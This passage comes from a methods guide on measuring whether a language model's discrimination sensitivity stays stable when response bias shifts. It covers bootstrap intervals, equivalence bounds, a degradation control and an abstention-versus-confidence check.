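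4. Check whether the version with shared sensitivities predicts new questions as well as the free version.
5. Resample whole questions, together with their responses in every condition, to get an interval for each change in sensitivity.

Before seeing the results, the tester should decide how large a change in sensitivity would matter, for example 0.2. Sensitivity then counts as stable only if the whole interval for the change lies between −0.2 and 0.2. An interval from −0.3 to 0.5 is inconclusive because it includes both zero and changes large enough to matter.

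The tester can also check the experiment by including a change that should lower sensitivity. On a reading test, this could mean deleting a random half of the sentences from each article. If the estimated sensitivities don't fall, the experiment is too imprecise, and stable estimates under other changes are only weak evidence that sensitivity stayed fixed.

A tester with access to option probabilities can add a check that doesn't depend on the fitted detection model. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reused 1,000 four-option questions from an earlier phase of the experiment, added a fifth choice for abstaining, and related the chance of abstaining to the language model's confidence and question difficulty. In the protocol above, the tester could measure confidence once, without a none option, and plot the rate of "none" answers against it for each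 condition. If only bias changes, the curve should shift sideways and keep the same steepness.

If sensitivity changes, the pattern can suggest why. Estimates that rise and fall with the criteria, whichever manipulation moved them, suggest unequal variance or a mixture of known and unknown questions. The tester can then fit easy and hard questions separately, or let the evidence for right answers have its own standard deviation. If sensitivity changes only in the share condition, that suggests the model processes the questions differently when it expects more of them to have no answer. If it changes only in the order condition, moving the none option has probably affected how well the model uses the other options, and the tester should report sensitivity separately for each layout.
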